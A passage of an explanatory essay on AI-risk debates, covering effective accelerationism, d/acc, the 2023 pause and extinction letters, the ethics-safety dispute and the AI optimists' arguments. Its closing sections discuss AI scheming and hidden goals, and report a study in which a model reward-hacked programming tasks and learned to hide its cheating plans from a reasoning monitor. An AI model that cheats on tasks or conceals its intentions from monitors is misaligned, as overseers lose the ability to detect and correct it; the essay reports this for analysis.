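Even without these slips, thermodynamics would be an odd foundation for a movement about speed. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system will not fall, but the law doesn't determine how fast it rises. Diamond, for example, is less stable than graphite at room temperature and pressure, yet diamonds last for billions of years. Rates are the subject of kinetics, and faster isn't always better there either, since chemists work hard to keep some reactions from running too fast.

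Deciding what to count is also difficult. If the aim were only to convert free energy into entropy, a lifeless planet painted black would do better than the Earth, because it would absorb about 40% more sunlight and turn all of it into waste heat. Verdon now talks about energy that a system captures to maintain itself and grow, which excludes the black planet. But physics gives no reason to prefer the growth of a forest, a city or a tumour, so somebody has to decide whose growth is worth having.

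A reader made much the same point in a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. If a doctor refused to treat your mother's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things, you would still want the treatment, even if everything the doctor said about the nitrogen cycle were correct. Philosophers have known since David Hume that a description of how things tend to go doesn't establish how people ought to act, and step 4 jumps from one to the other.

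Verdon replies that physics is the only impartial standard available. He thinks effective altruists try to maximise pleasure and minimise pain, which he regards as the body's noisy estimates of whether it will survive, so he would rather measure survival directly. He compares complaints that this leaves out what humans care about to complaints that Galileo moved the Earth from the centre of the universe. His blunter answer, which became the slogan "accelerate or die", is that any country, company or family that chooses to stand still will lose out to those that don't.

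The slogan is a better argument than the appeal to the universe, and it doesn't need thermodynamics. But it is advice about survival, so it holds only if building AI faster will help its followers survive, which the AI risk community disputes.

Verdon does not argue consistently from physics. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from a physical standpoint, then objected that a regime run by doomers would cause a lot of it. He also said that nobody can stop progress, yet he fears that regulators will, and he urges people to be optimistic because beliefs about the future tend to come true. He calls this "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle, and accuses doomers of bringing about the AI they dread. The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI gives that accusation some support. But if beliefs can steer AI, its direction is not a law of nature. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism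 Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* argues that the talk of inevitability makes e/acc authoritarian, because it puts the demands of technology above human dignity.

### Competition as the safeguard

Step 5 is the strongest part of the argument, and it draws more on economics and evolution than on physics. Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem of the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their version, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness among its members. Markets similarly learn much more than a ministry that picks one approach, because many companies try different things, most fail, and the rest copy what worked.

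Fisher's mechanism works only if there are survivors, though. Hsu told Verdon that doomers want as much variety as possible, provided someone reduces the risk of it going very badly for humans. Verdon replied that they can't have both, because disruptive inventions come from the same unpredictable extremes as disasters, and a society that suppresses those extremes becomes brittle. He compared it to investing, where people who stay out of the market keep their money safe but never grow rich.

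Unlike an investor who loses everything, however, an extinct species can't start again. If a society took a gamble every year that made it richer but had a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of lasting a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. So a lot depends on whether regulators can prevent the worst outcomes while preserving the good ones. They have done this in aviation, where deaths per flight fell enormously while air travel grew. Accelerationists would counter that safety rules helped make American nuclear reactors too expensive to build.

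Verdon also relies on markets to keep AIs on humanity's side. A company is already a mixture of people, computers and procedures, he says, and trade turns its self-interest into something like altruism by paying it to serve others. This works well enough when buyers can judge what they are getting and go elsewhere, but it doesn't protect third parties well, and buyers can't easily tell what a model will do in an untested situation. Markets would serve machines if machines came to own most of the capital and earn most of the income, and step 3 doesn't rule this out because it doesn't require civilisation's most useful members to be people.

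He replies that current models have "little to no interest" in their own persistence. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man without a memory in the film *Memento*. He accepts that this could change, and thinks that if it did, people who threaten to bomb data centres would be the ones to provoke a war. He may be right, but AI alignment then depends on a feature of today's products that he doesn't expect to last.

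Verdon most fears a large gap in capability, in which one company or government has an AI so far ahead that it can predict and control everybody else. He wants open-source models, many competing laboratories, and something like a Second Amendment right to own computing power. Hsu added the political argument that dangerous AI would have to be stopped everywhere, and that anyone able to do this would be a world government with a monopoly on the most powerful technology there is. This is a serious objection to a permanent worldwide ban, but a weaker one to milder rules such as safety audits, which one country can impose on its own companies. Verdon used to want no centralisation at all, but now thinks government might set one or two broad controls, as the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. He still thinks no regulation is best for now.

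### Would e/acc accept the end of humanity?

Jezos and bayeslord wrote that their movement feels no special loyalty to biology as the basis of minds and living things. They expected later generations to see attachment to the human form as people now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Critics took this as an admission that the movement would let machines replace people. Yudkowsky thought he and Jezos largely agreed about what would happen but disagreed about whether it would be good.

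Sympathisers call that unfair because, as they read him, Jezos wants more consciousness in the universe, so a machine that killed eight billion conscious beings would be a disaster by his own standard. They add that he expects markets to prevent it. Many people who used the label had never thought about the question, and informal surveys in 2023 found that only about 15% of those who used it accepted the replacement of humanity.

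In 2026, Verdon expects some people to stay as they are, some to alter their genes with AI's help and some to merge with machines, with purely synthetic minds existing alongside them all. He hopes for symbiosis and would upload himself. When Hsu described someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity, Verdon said he understood the feeling, since evolution selects for creatures that want their genes to persist, but that people should look at the whole system from outside. He doesn't seek human extinction, but he doesn't treat human survival as essential either. His evolutionary explanation doesn't show that wanting humanity to survive is mistaken, and it would apply equally to his own wish for civilisation to persist.

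The *Notes* also dismiss, in one sentence, the worry that the successors might be "zombies", intelligent but without inner experience. Jezos and bayeslord claim that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence. If they are wrong, a galaxy full of unconscious machines would rank very high on the Kardashev scale even though no one in it could enjoy anything.

### From Twitter joke to manifesto

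Verdon's tactics on Twitter explain the spread of e/acc better than any of this does. He thought the site's algorithm rewarded both strong agreement and strong disagreement, which would push opinion on any question to two extremes. The doomers held one extreme, so he set out to occupy the other. He made his Jezos persona louder than himself and found that posting a hundred short tweets a day reached far more people than a careful argument. The movement also gave its opponents an unflattering name, "decels".

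By summer 2023, Andreessen, Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and many other founders and investors had put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. For most of them it meant that technology is good and that critics had been too gloomy for too long. It also suited their business. Mother Jones quotes a Jezos post calling charity "a waste" compared with investing in startups, and Andreessen's view that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, argues in *Effective obfuscation* that both effective altruism and e/acc put a thin layer of philosophy over Silicon Valley's usual impulses.

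Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on 16 October 2023. It is a list of declarations, most beginning "We believe", and it names Jezos, bayeslord and Land among its "patron saints". Its list of enemies includes sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, the precautionary principle and "existential risk". Andreessen wants to raise everyone to the rich world's level of energy use, then multiply that by a thousand. If the rich world's level means America's, about four times the world average, Sagan's formula gives about 1.09 on the Kardashev scale, just past Type I.

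Andreessen left out the strangest part of e/acc, the idea that machines might succeed humans. His "techno-capital machine" works for people, and he insists that they will always control it. Readers who disliked the idea of machine successors could therefore support his version, but he gives no reason why the machine should remain under human control once it is more intelligent than its owners.

The manifesto's harshest claim is that slowing AI down kills people, and that deaths an AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Yudkowsky had argued much the same in 2000. The argument leaves out the people who might die if AI is developed too quickly.

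### Forbes names Verdon

Forbes identified Verdon as Jezos at the start of December 2023. Its reporters had asked a forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver to compare recordings of the two, and the voices matched. The account had 67,100 followers at the time, according to Studio Dirt. Forbes said the public had an interest in knowing who he was. That argument has some merit, since Verdon was campaigning against AI regulation while building an AI company that he had compared to the Manhattan Project. But people on every side condemned the magazine, including some who thought his ideas might get everyone killed. Verdon confirmed the story and used the attention to publicise Extropic.

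The timing was good for publicity. OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman two weeks earlier and then taken him back, and Torres noted in Truthdig that the press had presented the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. That month, eighteen months after the first tweet, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo argued against e/acc at a defence conference, calling it "effective acceleration". She said that moving fast and breaking things was too dangerous with AI.

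### Buterin's alternative

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for another kind of acceleration in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed with Andreessen that technology had made life enormously better and that most attempts to hold it back had done harm. But he thought AI was different because it could become a new species that outclasses people, and he put the chance of doom at about 10%. He also distrusted most plans for controlling AI because they would give great power to a few companies or governments.

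He proposed asking whether each technology helps attackers or defenders. He argued that people can live freely without a strong ruler to protect them when defence is easier than attack, but that otherwise they must either suffer attacks or accept such a ruler. Societies should therefore speed up defensive technology first. He called this approach d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include better air filters and vaccines against pandemics, software that programmers can prove secure, and tools that help the public judge whether a claim is true. He thought profit alone wouldn't produce enough of these, so people would have to choose them deliberately. His approach is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but he is much more suspicious of central power than Bostrom is.

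The podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism, said the essay may be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes have ever shared approvingly. A one-day d/acc summit took place at an Ethereum conference in November 2024. Its last session, *d/acc closing panel* (2024), included Buterin, Dourado and Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent from the blogs.

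It is hard to sort technologies into defensive and offensive. A program that finds security flaws is defensive if the software's owner runs it first and offensive if a thief does. Research that leads to a vaccine may also show how to make a virus worse. It also isn't clear how defences such as air filters would help against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin has since accepted that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he proposed legal liability for harm done with AI. As a last resort, he also proposed hardware that would let governments cut the world's computing power by 90% or more for a year or two, which few people who call themselves e/acc would support.

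Buterin and Verdon debated each other in March 2026 on the podcast of a16z's cryptocurrency arm. In the notes to the episode, *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), the hosts said the central question was whether people can steer acceleration at all. Both men favour open source and fear concentrated power. Buterin thinks people can choose which technologies arrive first, while Verdon mostly thinks the market will choose and that whoever tries to overrule it will end up with too much power.

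### The movement by 2026

E/acc never had members or elections, and called itself leaderless. The closest it came to a formal organisation was Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit founded in 2024 to oppose "the escalating panic around AI", according to its *About Us* page. Verdon joined the board, which was chaired by Perry Metzger, a veteran of the Extropian mailing list. Soon after the launch, Transformer reported that Brian Chau, the nonprofit's founder and director, had a history of racist and sexist remarks. The group's website now lists Chau among its alumni and names no successor.

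The large donations went to a super PAC run by party professionals rather than to the effective accelerationist movement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and a16z backed it in August 2025. One of its leaders had worked for the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and the other for the Republican Mitt Romney, according to Fortune (2025).

Verdon still runs Extropic and is working with researchers from neuroscientist Karl Friston's laboratory on papers to formalize his philosophy. He said on Manifold that he had wanted to shift opinion so that governments would not over-regulate AI. "And we won, right? At least for now," he said, adding that the pendulum might be swinging back. American policy did move his way after 2024, but how much credit he can claim is doubtful, because investors with a financial interest in light regulation and officials worried about China would have pushed in the same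 direction without him. He did give them a vocabulary, and he made it respectable in San Francisco to say that AI should be developed faster.

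## 2023: open letters divide the critics of AI

The people who wanted to restrain AI companies spent much of 2023 arguing with one another. Safety researchers and AI ethicists had been wary of each other for years, and two open letters that spring turned that wariness into a public quarrel. The ethicists mainly complained that talk of extinction would distract people from the harms AI was already causing.

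### The pause letter

The first letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute also wanted new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media.

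Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute (Fortune, 2023). Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio were among the early signatories of its 2023 letter calling for a pause on AI development. The letter has since gathered 31,810 signatures, though more than four times as many people have signed the institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence. Some of the early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

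No laboratory paused. It was also unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) offered only a rough measure, the amount of computation in a training run.

Yudkowsky didn't sign, because he thought the institute was asking for too little. In an article for TIME the next day, he predicted that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, everyone on Earth would die. He thought making such a system safe could easily take thirty years, and people would get only one try. He considered a six-month pause better than nothing, but he wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large computing cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

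Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Over the next two days Yudkowsky added notes explaining that he meant conventional strikes, which the other country might answer with nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he did not expect any government to adopt the plan. That May, campaigners founded the protest group PauseAI because they wanted a longer pause than the one the institute had proposed.

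### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The institute's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Timnit Gebru, the linguists Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, and Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. (She is not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate.) The paper compared language models to parrots because the models string words together by probability, without understanding them. The four disliked seeing their work used as evidence for "powerful digital minds" and replied three days later.

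Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with several of the institute's recommendations, including watermarks, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They accused the institute of ignoring present harms: companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data, synthetic media was spreading widely, and a few people were gaining too much power. They argued that talk of machine minds shifts blame away from the people who build and sell the systems. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products produce. They also wanted the people AI affects most to have a say, such as gig workers, artists, and the workers who filter disturbing material out of chatbots' answers.

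This was a little unfair. The institute had asked whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda", and had written that unelected tech leaders should not make such decisions. Its letter therefore covered two of the three harms, though only as future dangers, and left out exploited workers and stolen data.

The institute replied the same day that present harms and future dangers are "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI.

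### One sentence about extinction

The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, appeared on 30 May and was one sentence long. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that governments and industry should address misinformation and malicious use as well as the risk of extinction.

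The center wanted to make it easier for experts to voice such fears and to see how many others shared them. Its statement asked for no particular policy, so the heads of the laboratories could sign without giving anything up, whereas the pause would have halted their most important work. The list of signatories did not reassure people who already suspected that companies liked talking about extinction.

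### The distraction argument

The following month *Nature* joined in with an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. The distraction argument combines separate claims about attention, money and companies' interests, and any of them could be true without the others.

The claim about attention is that editors, lawmakers and voters can think about only so many problems at once. A Senate committee that spends its one hearing of the month on rogue superintelligence won't spend it on police use of facial recognition.

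Money and talented people are also scarce. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022, Open Philanthropy's technology fellowship also placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, record ethicists' related complaint that the safety community is better at recruiting students and helps staff the companies that do the harm.

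The claim about companies is the most distrustful. A firm that warns its product might end the world also tells investors and recruits how powerful that product is. Bristow and colleagues add that the firm can present itself as the only expert able to help frightened regulators, and that rules for future superintelligence may not cover today's products. Loi and colleagues point out that extinction is a comfortable risk for a business, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell said the pause letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. The Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, and Musk started his own AI company in 2023.

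### What safety researchers say in reply

Writing from the safety side in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) questions whether the total amount of attention is fixed. Frightening headlines about extinction may make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally. If ethics' share of all coverage of those dangers fell from half to a third while the total doubled, coverage of ethics would still grow by a third.

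Häggström cites two early studies that fit this picture. Erich Grunewald found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose after the letters of 2023. In an experiment, Daniel Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety supported work on ethical problems more strongly. Neither study is strong evidence. ChatGPT was drawing wide attention to AI in 2023, so AI ethics might have gained even more attention and funding without the letters.

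Häggström had expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that the demand came overwhelmingly from ethicists. The ethicists' own grievance is that safety advocates ignore their concerns, which can happen without anyone telling them to be quiet. Bristow and colleagues record safety advocates dismissing bias and discrimination as "pet issues".

Some safety advocates also think the distraction argument gets the burden of proof wrong. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the *Nature* editorial, Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. For AI that might kill everyone, he suggests a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk based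 on the safety record of commercial aviation, which is about one serious accident in ten million flights. He doubts that *Nature*'s editors could be nearly that confident.

The usual objection to Price's principle is that anyone could demand anything by describing a large enough catastrophe. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Loi and colleagues reply that those figures are opinions about something that has never happened, unlike the observed frequency of plane crashes. If that is right, it weakens the case for any particular number but doesn't show that the true number is low. Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss extinction, but a newspaper or a foundation can't use it to decide how to divide its time between extinction and everything else.

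The reply to the argument about company interests is that a warning can be true even if it benefits the companies, as with Yandle's bootleggers. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethicists would settle for an admission that talk of existential risk helps the companies, whether or not the risk is real. That admission seems easy to make, and there is reasonable evidence that such talk does help them.

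### Does reading about extinction change what people worry about?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention in three experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would see different content in the same tone.

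Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about it, raising their rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

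| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
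| Impact if they happen | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Only one row supports the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, but the result narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. Based on a calculation from the June figures, a real fall of up to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is still possible, but one as large as May's is unlikely.

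Participants in every group also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. So a few frightening headlines don't seem to make ordinary readers forget about bias or lost jobs.

The design favors the safety side in one respect, because survey respondents can rate every danger ten out of ten, while an editor has limited space on the front page. The experiments also measured people's concern just after they had read five headlines, whereas the distraction argument is mostly about years of coverage and about people who must choose which dangers to prioritize. By 2024 the control group had also lived through a year of news about AI doom.

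### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked at researchers instead of the public. They searched the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keyword lists, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed.

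They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers. In 83.1% of the collaborations they counted, both authors were in the same field. If authors had chosen partners without regard to field, the figure would have been nearer half. The two groups are also further apart in the wider network than chance would predict. At most five co-author links separate the two researchers in 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

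The separation is real, but the paper overstates it by calling it "deeply insular". Under the paper's own classification, 51% of the repeat authors are mixed, meaning that keywords from both fields appear in their work. The published percentages match exactly if every author counted belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned them to a side. Either way, the 83.1% figure provides little information about the half who work in both fields.

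Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1%. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figures are still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of the concentration comes from a few people writing a great many papers, and it would exist without any dispute between the two fields.

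Co-authorship also cannot show whether the letters did any damage. Researchers may read and cite people they never write with, and many ethicists publish in law or sociology journals that the study leaves out.

Neither study tests the claims about lawmakers and funders, which matter most for policy. Testing them would require comparing hearing agendas or a foundation's grants with what they would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction. The fellowship in Heinrich's office shows how a funder can gain influence, but not what the senator neglected as a result. The Senate's long series of AI forums, which Heinrich helped lead, ended with few concrete recommendations beyond more investment in AI, so safety advocates gained very little even if they had captured the process.

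### Attempts at common ground

That disappointing outcome is part of the argument of Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground*. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, two policy researchers at Georgetown University, thought that doomers and ethicists were clearing the field for industry lobbyists by attacking each other. They proposed measures that each side could support for its own reasons:

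- Government should hire and pay enough people who understand AI to regulate it.
- Researchers need better ways to measure what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are.
- Independent auditors should check AI companies, perhaps under a public board like the one that oversees financial auditors.
- A public body with powers to investigate should track AI incidents, as happens in aviation.
- Companies should disclose information such as training data, test results and how they manage risk.
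- The law should make clear who pays when AI causes harm.

Both groups asked for much of this in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute wanted audits and liability, and Gebru and colleagues wanted disclosure and accountability. But an auditor with a limited budget must still decide whether to test a model for discrimination in hiring or for help with biological weapons, and auditing would not address Gebru's objection to building general-purpose AI in the first place.

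Bristow and colleagues think the two camps are partly a stereotype that people have begun to conform to. Many researchers hold views from both, and some of the most vocal participants in the debate, such as open-source programmers and investors, belong to neither. Bristow and colleagues suggest that institutions give separate teams responsibility for separate risks, that researchers test disputed claims where they can, and that people publicly acknowledge when they agree with the other side. But they accept that many of the disagreements stem from one about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also withheld some references to protect individuals, which suggests how bitter the quarrel had become.

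Writing for AlgorithmWatch, Loi and colleagues take long-term risks seriously, but they argue that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermists multiply small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people, because the results outweigh any violation of people's rights today. They also think these calculations favour disasters that are easy to model. Human rights abuses could lead to collapse by weakening democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against any serious threat, and they find this about as plausible as a collapse caused by misaligned AI.

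This is a good objection to Bostrom's arithmetic, but many safety advocates can make their case without counting future people. Häggström has become less keen on using longtermist arguments in public, and prefers to tell people that they and their families may die within years. Loi and colleagues would still ask how anyone can put a probability on that.

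## Late 2023 onward: the AI optimists' technical case and the replies

In late November 2023 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay, "AI is easy to control", in which they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering". Belrose led research at the nonprofit EleutherAI on what happens inside language models, and Pope was a doctoral student in computer science. *The conscience of AI*, Oregon State University's profile of Pope, puts his own estimate of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%. He thought that many of the arguments people made before any significant AI existed had "turned out to be totally wrong".

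Belrose and Pope launched the essay on a website called AI Optimists. Their views differ from e/acc's, though the two are easy to confuse. Verdon trusts competition to keep AI useful and doesn't treat human survival as essential. Belrose and Pope want AI to share human values and expect that it will because of how neural networks learn, a claim researchers can test. Both had worked on alignment, so they argued with the AI risk community on its own forums and in its own vocabulary.

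They did oppose a pause. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, published that September, Belrose argued that a pause would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, make a sudden jump in capability more likely, and push research underground or into countries with looser rules. But Pope worried that AI would be so easy to control that governments and companies could use it to gain extreme power. He thought regulation could increase or reduce this risk, and that a pause covering every leading laboratory would probably spread power more widely. *Against doom and pause AI*, a reading list of optimist writing, recommends interpretability research, safety tests and criteria for releasing models over campaigning for a pause.

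Some people on LessWrong disliked the name more than the argument. One commenter asked Belrose not to divide friends into tribes of optimists and pessimists. Another replied that rationalists and effective altruists were already a community of pessimists, and that the optimists were reacting to this.

### What training does

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with the text a user types. At first the weights are random and the model produces gibberish. Developers improve the weights with a method called gradient descent.

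Take a model with a single weight, *w*, which multiplies whatever number it receives by *w*. The developer gives it 3 and wants the answer 6. If *w* starts at 1, the answer is 3, and the squared error, known as the loss, is 9. Calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast it changes as *w* changes:

slope = 2 × 3 × (3*w* − 6) = −18

The slope is negative, so raising *w* will reduce the loss. The developer moves *w* a small step in that direction, say a hundredth of the slope:

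new *w* = 1 − 0.01 × (−18) = 1.18

The answer is now 3.54 and the loss is about 6.05. After many such steps, *w* settles near 2. A large model has billions of weights, and at each step the computer calculates a slope for all of them at once.

### Reading and editing every weight

Belrose and Pope compared training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they can only set an example, reward and punish, yet most people turn out reasonably decent. The essay called AI a "white box" because developers can read and change every connection in it. Belrose and Pope therefore expected developers to do much better than parents.

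Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), skimmed the essay and was unimpressed. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) wrote that there is a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what goes on in them. He expected researchers to close that gap eventually, but thought they would first learn how to make the models much more capable. He also thought somebody would then do so.

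Pope replied, with some irritation, that Soares had misread the argument. Gradient descent works whether or not anyone understands the model. In the example with one weight, the slope alone gives the direction to move in. Pope is right about what the essay meant. But developers who don't understand the model depend entirely on the loss, because training improves whatever the loss measures.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, replied more patiently in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (Byrnes, 2023). He suggested that everybody stop saying "white box" and agree on two facts. The first is that developers can view and adjust every weight in a language model, which nobody can do even with a mouse's brain. The second is that if a model answers "apple" when someone expected "banana", explaining why might take decades of work, whereas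 the designers of an aeroplane that pitched to one side could probably explain it quickly.

He also thought the essay gave parents too much credit, and he found the claim that adults shape children into kind people almost as absurd as saying that adults give them four-chambered hearts. Children want to fit in and imitate the people around them mainly because evolution gave them those drives, and nobody knows how to write them into an AI. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, by a campaigner for a moratorium on AI, asks readers to imagine raising an alien child who instinctively cares about sorting pebbles. Rewards might teach the child your language without making it lose interest in pebbles.

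Research since then has supported Soares more than anyone who hoped that access would soon bring understanding. Researchers can identify some of the concepts a model uses and trace some of the steps by which it reaches an answer, but nobody can fully explain how a large model works. Researchers can also change what a model does by directly adjusting its internal activity, which no employer could do to a human employee, so the optimists' comparison is partly right.

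### Can a hidden plan survive training?

Belrose and Pope's second argument is that training acts on the whole system, including any harmful part. If an AI were secretly planning to kill its users, they wrote, gradient descent would "notice" and make such plans less likely. The word is a metaphor. The planning would take up weights that could be used to produce better answers, and the gradient would push those weights towards that use. Over many steps, training should therefore repurpose the weights and remove the plan.

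The moratorium campaigner points out in reply that the loss depends only on what the model produces. Suppose one model wants to help and another wants something strange, but the second is clever enough to realise that its developers will change it unless it scores well during training. Both give the same answers, so both have the same loss. Training will make the second model better at scoring well, but there is no particular reason it would change what the model wants.

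Which of these happens depends on whether a hidden goal makes the model perform worse in training. Belrose and Pope assume it does, by enough for training to remove the goal. Byrnes answered that a person can keep a secret desire for years, through millions of other thoughts, without the brain erasing it. He thinks the brain changes desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example shows that a learning system can keep hidden desires, but not that a language model will.

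Three months later Belrose and Pope criticized another argument for expecting AIs to have hidden goals, known as the counting argument. The safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had discussed it in a report on "scheming", meaning that an AI pretends to be aligned while it waits for a chance to take power. According to this argument, a schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to behave well until the chance comes. An honest model needs one of the few acceptable goals. There are many more possible schemers than honest models, so training seems more likely to produce a schemer.

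In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove neural networks never work. Suppose a network has learned to label ten photographs as cats or dogs and must now label ten new ones. Only one of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible sets of labels is entirely right, so counting alone gives the network about a 0.1% chance of a perfect score. Real networks do far better, because training doesn't choose among the possibilities at random. This is a good answer to anyone who relies on counting, but it doesn't address the campaigner's argument, which would hold even if only one schemer were possible, provided that it scored as well as an honest model.

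*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, which OpenAI researchers published in March 2025, describes a model that learned during training to cheat on programming tasks. It often wrote down its intention to cheat in its reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. The researchers had a second model read those notes and penalised the first whenever they contained such a plan. The first model learned to leave the plans out, but it still often cheated. Nothing in this suggests a plot to take power, but training removed the visible sign of a behaviour while much of the behaviour continued, which Belrose and Pope's argument gives little reason to expect. Belrose and Pope could fairly answer that the researchers penalised the wrong thing, and the researchers themselves advised developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its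 reasoning.

### Knowing human values and caring about them

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, much of which concerns how people ought to treat one another. Belrose and Pope argued that values must be fairly simple, because children pick them up within a few years and nearly everyone in a society understands them. They therefore expected a model to learn morality well before it learned anything dangerous, and then to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful.

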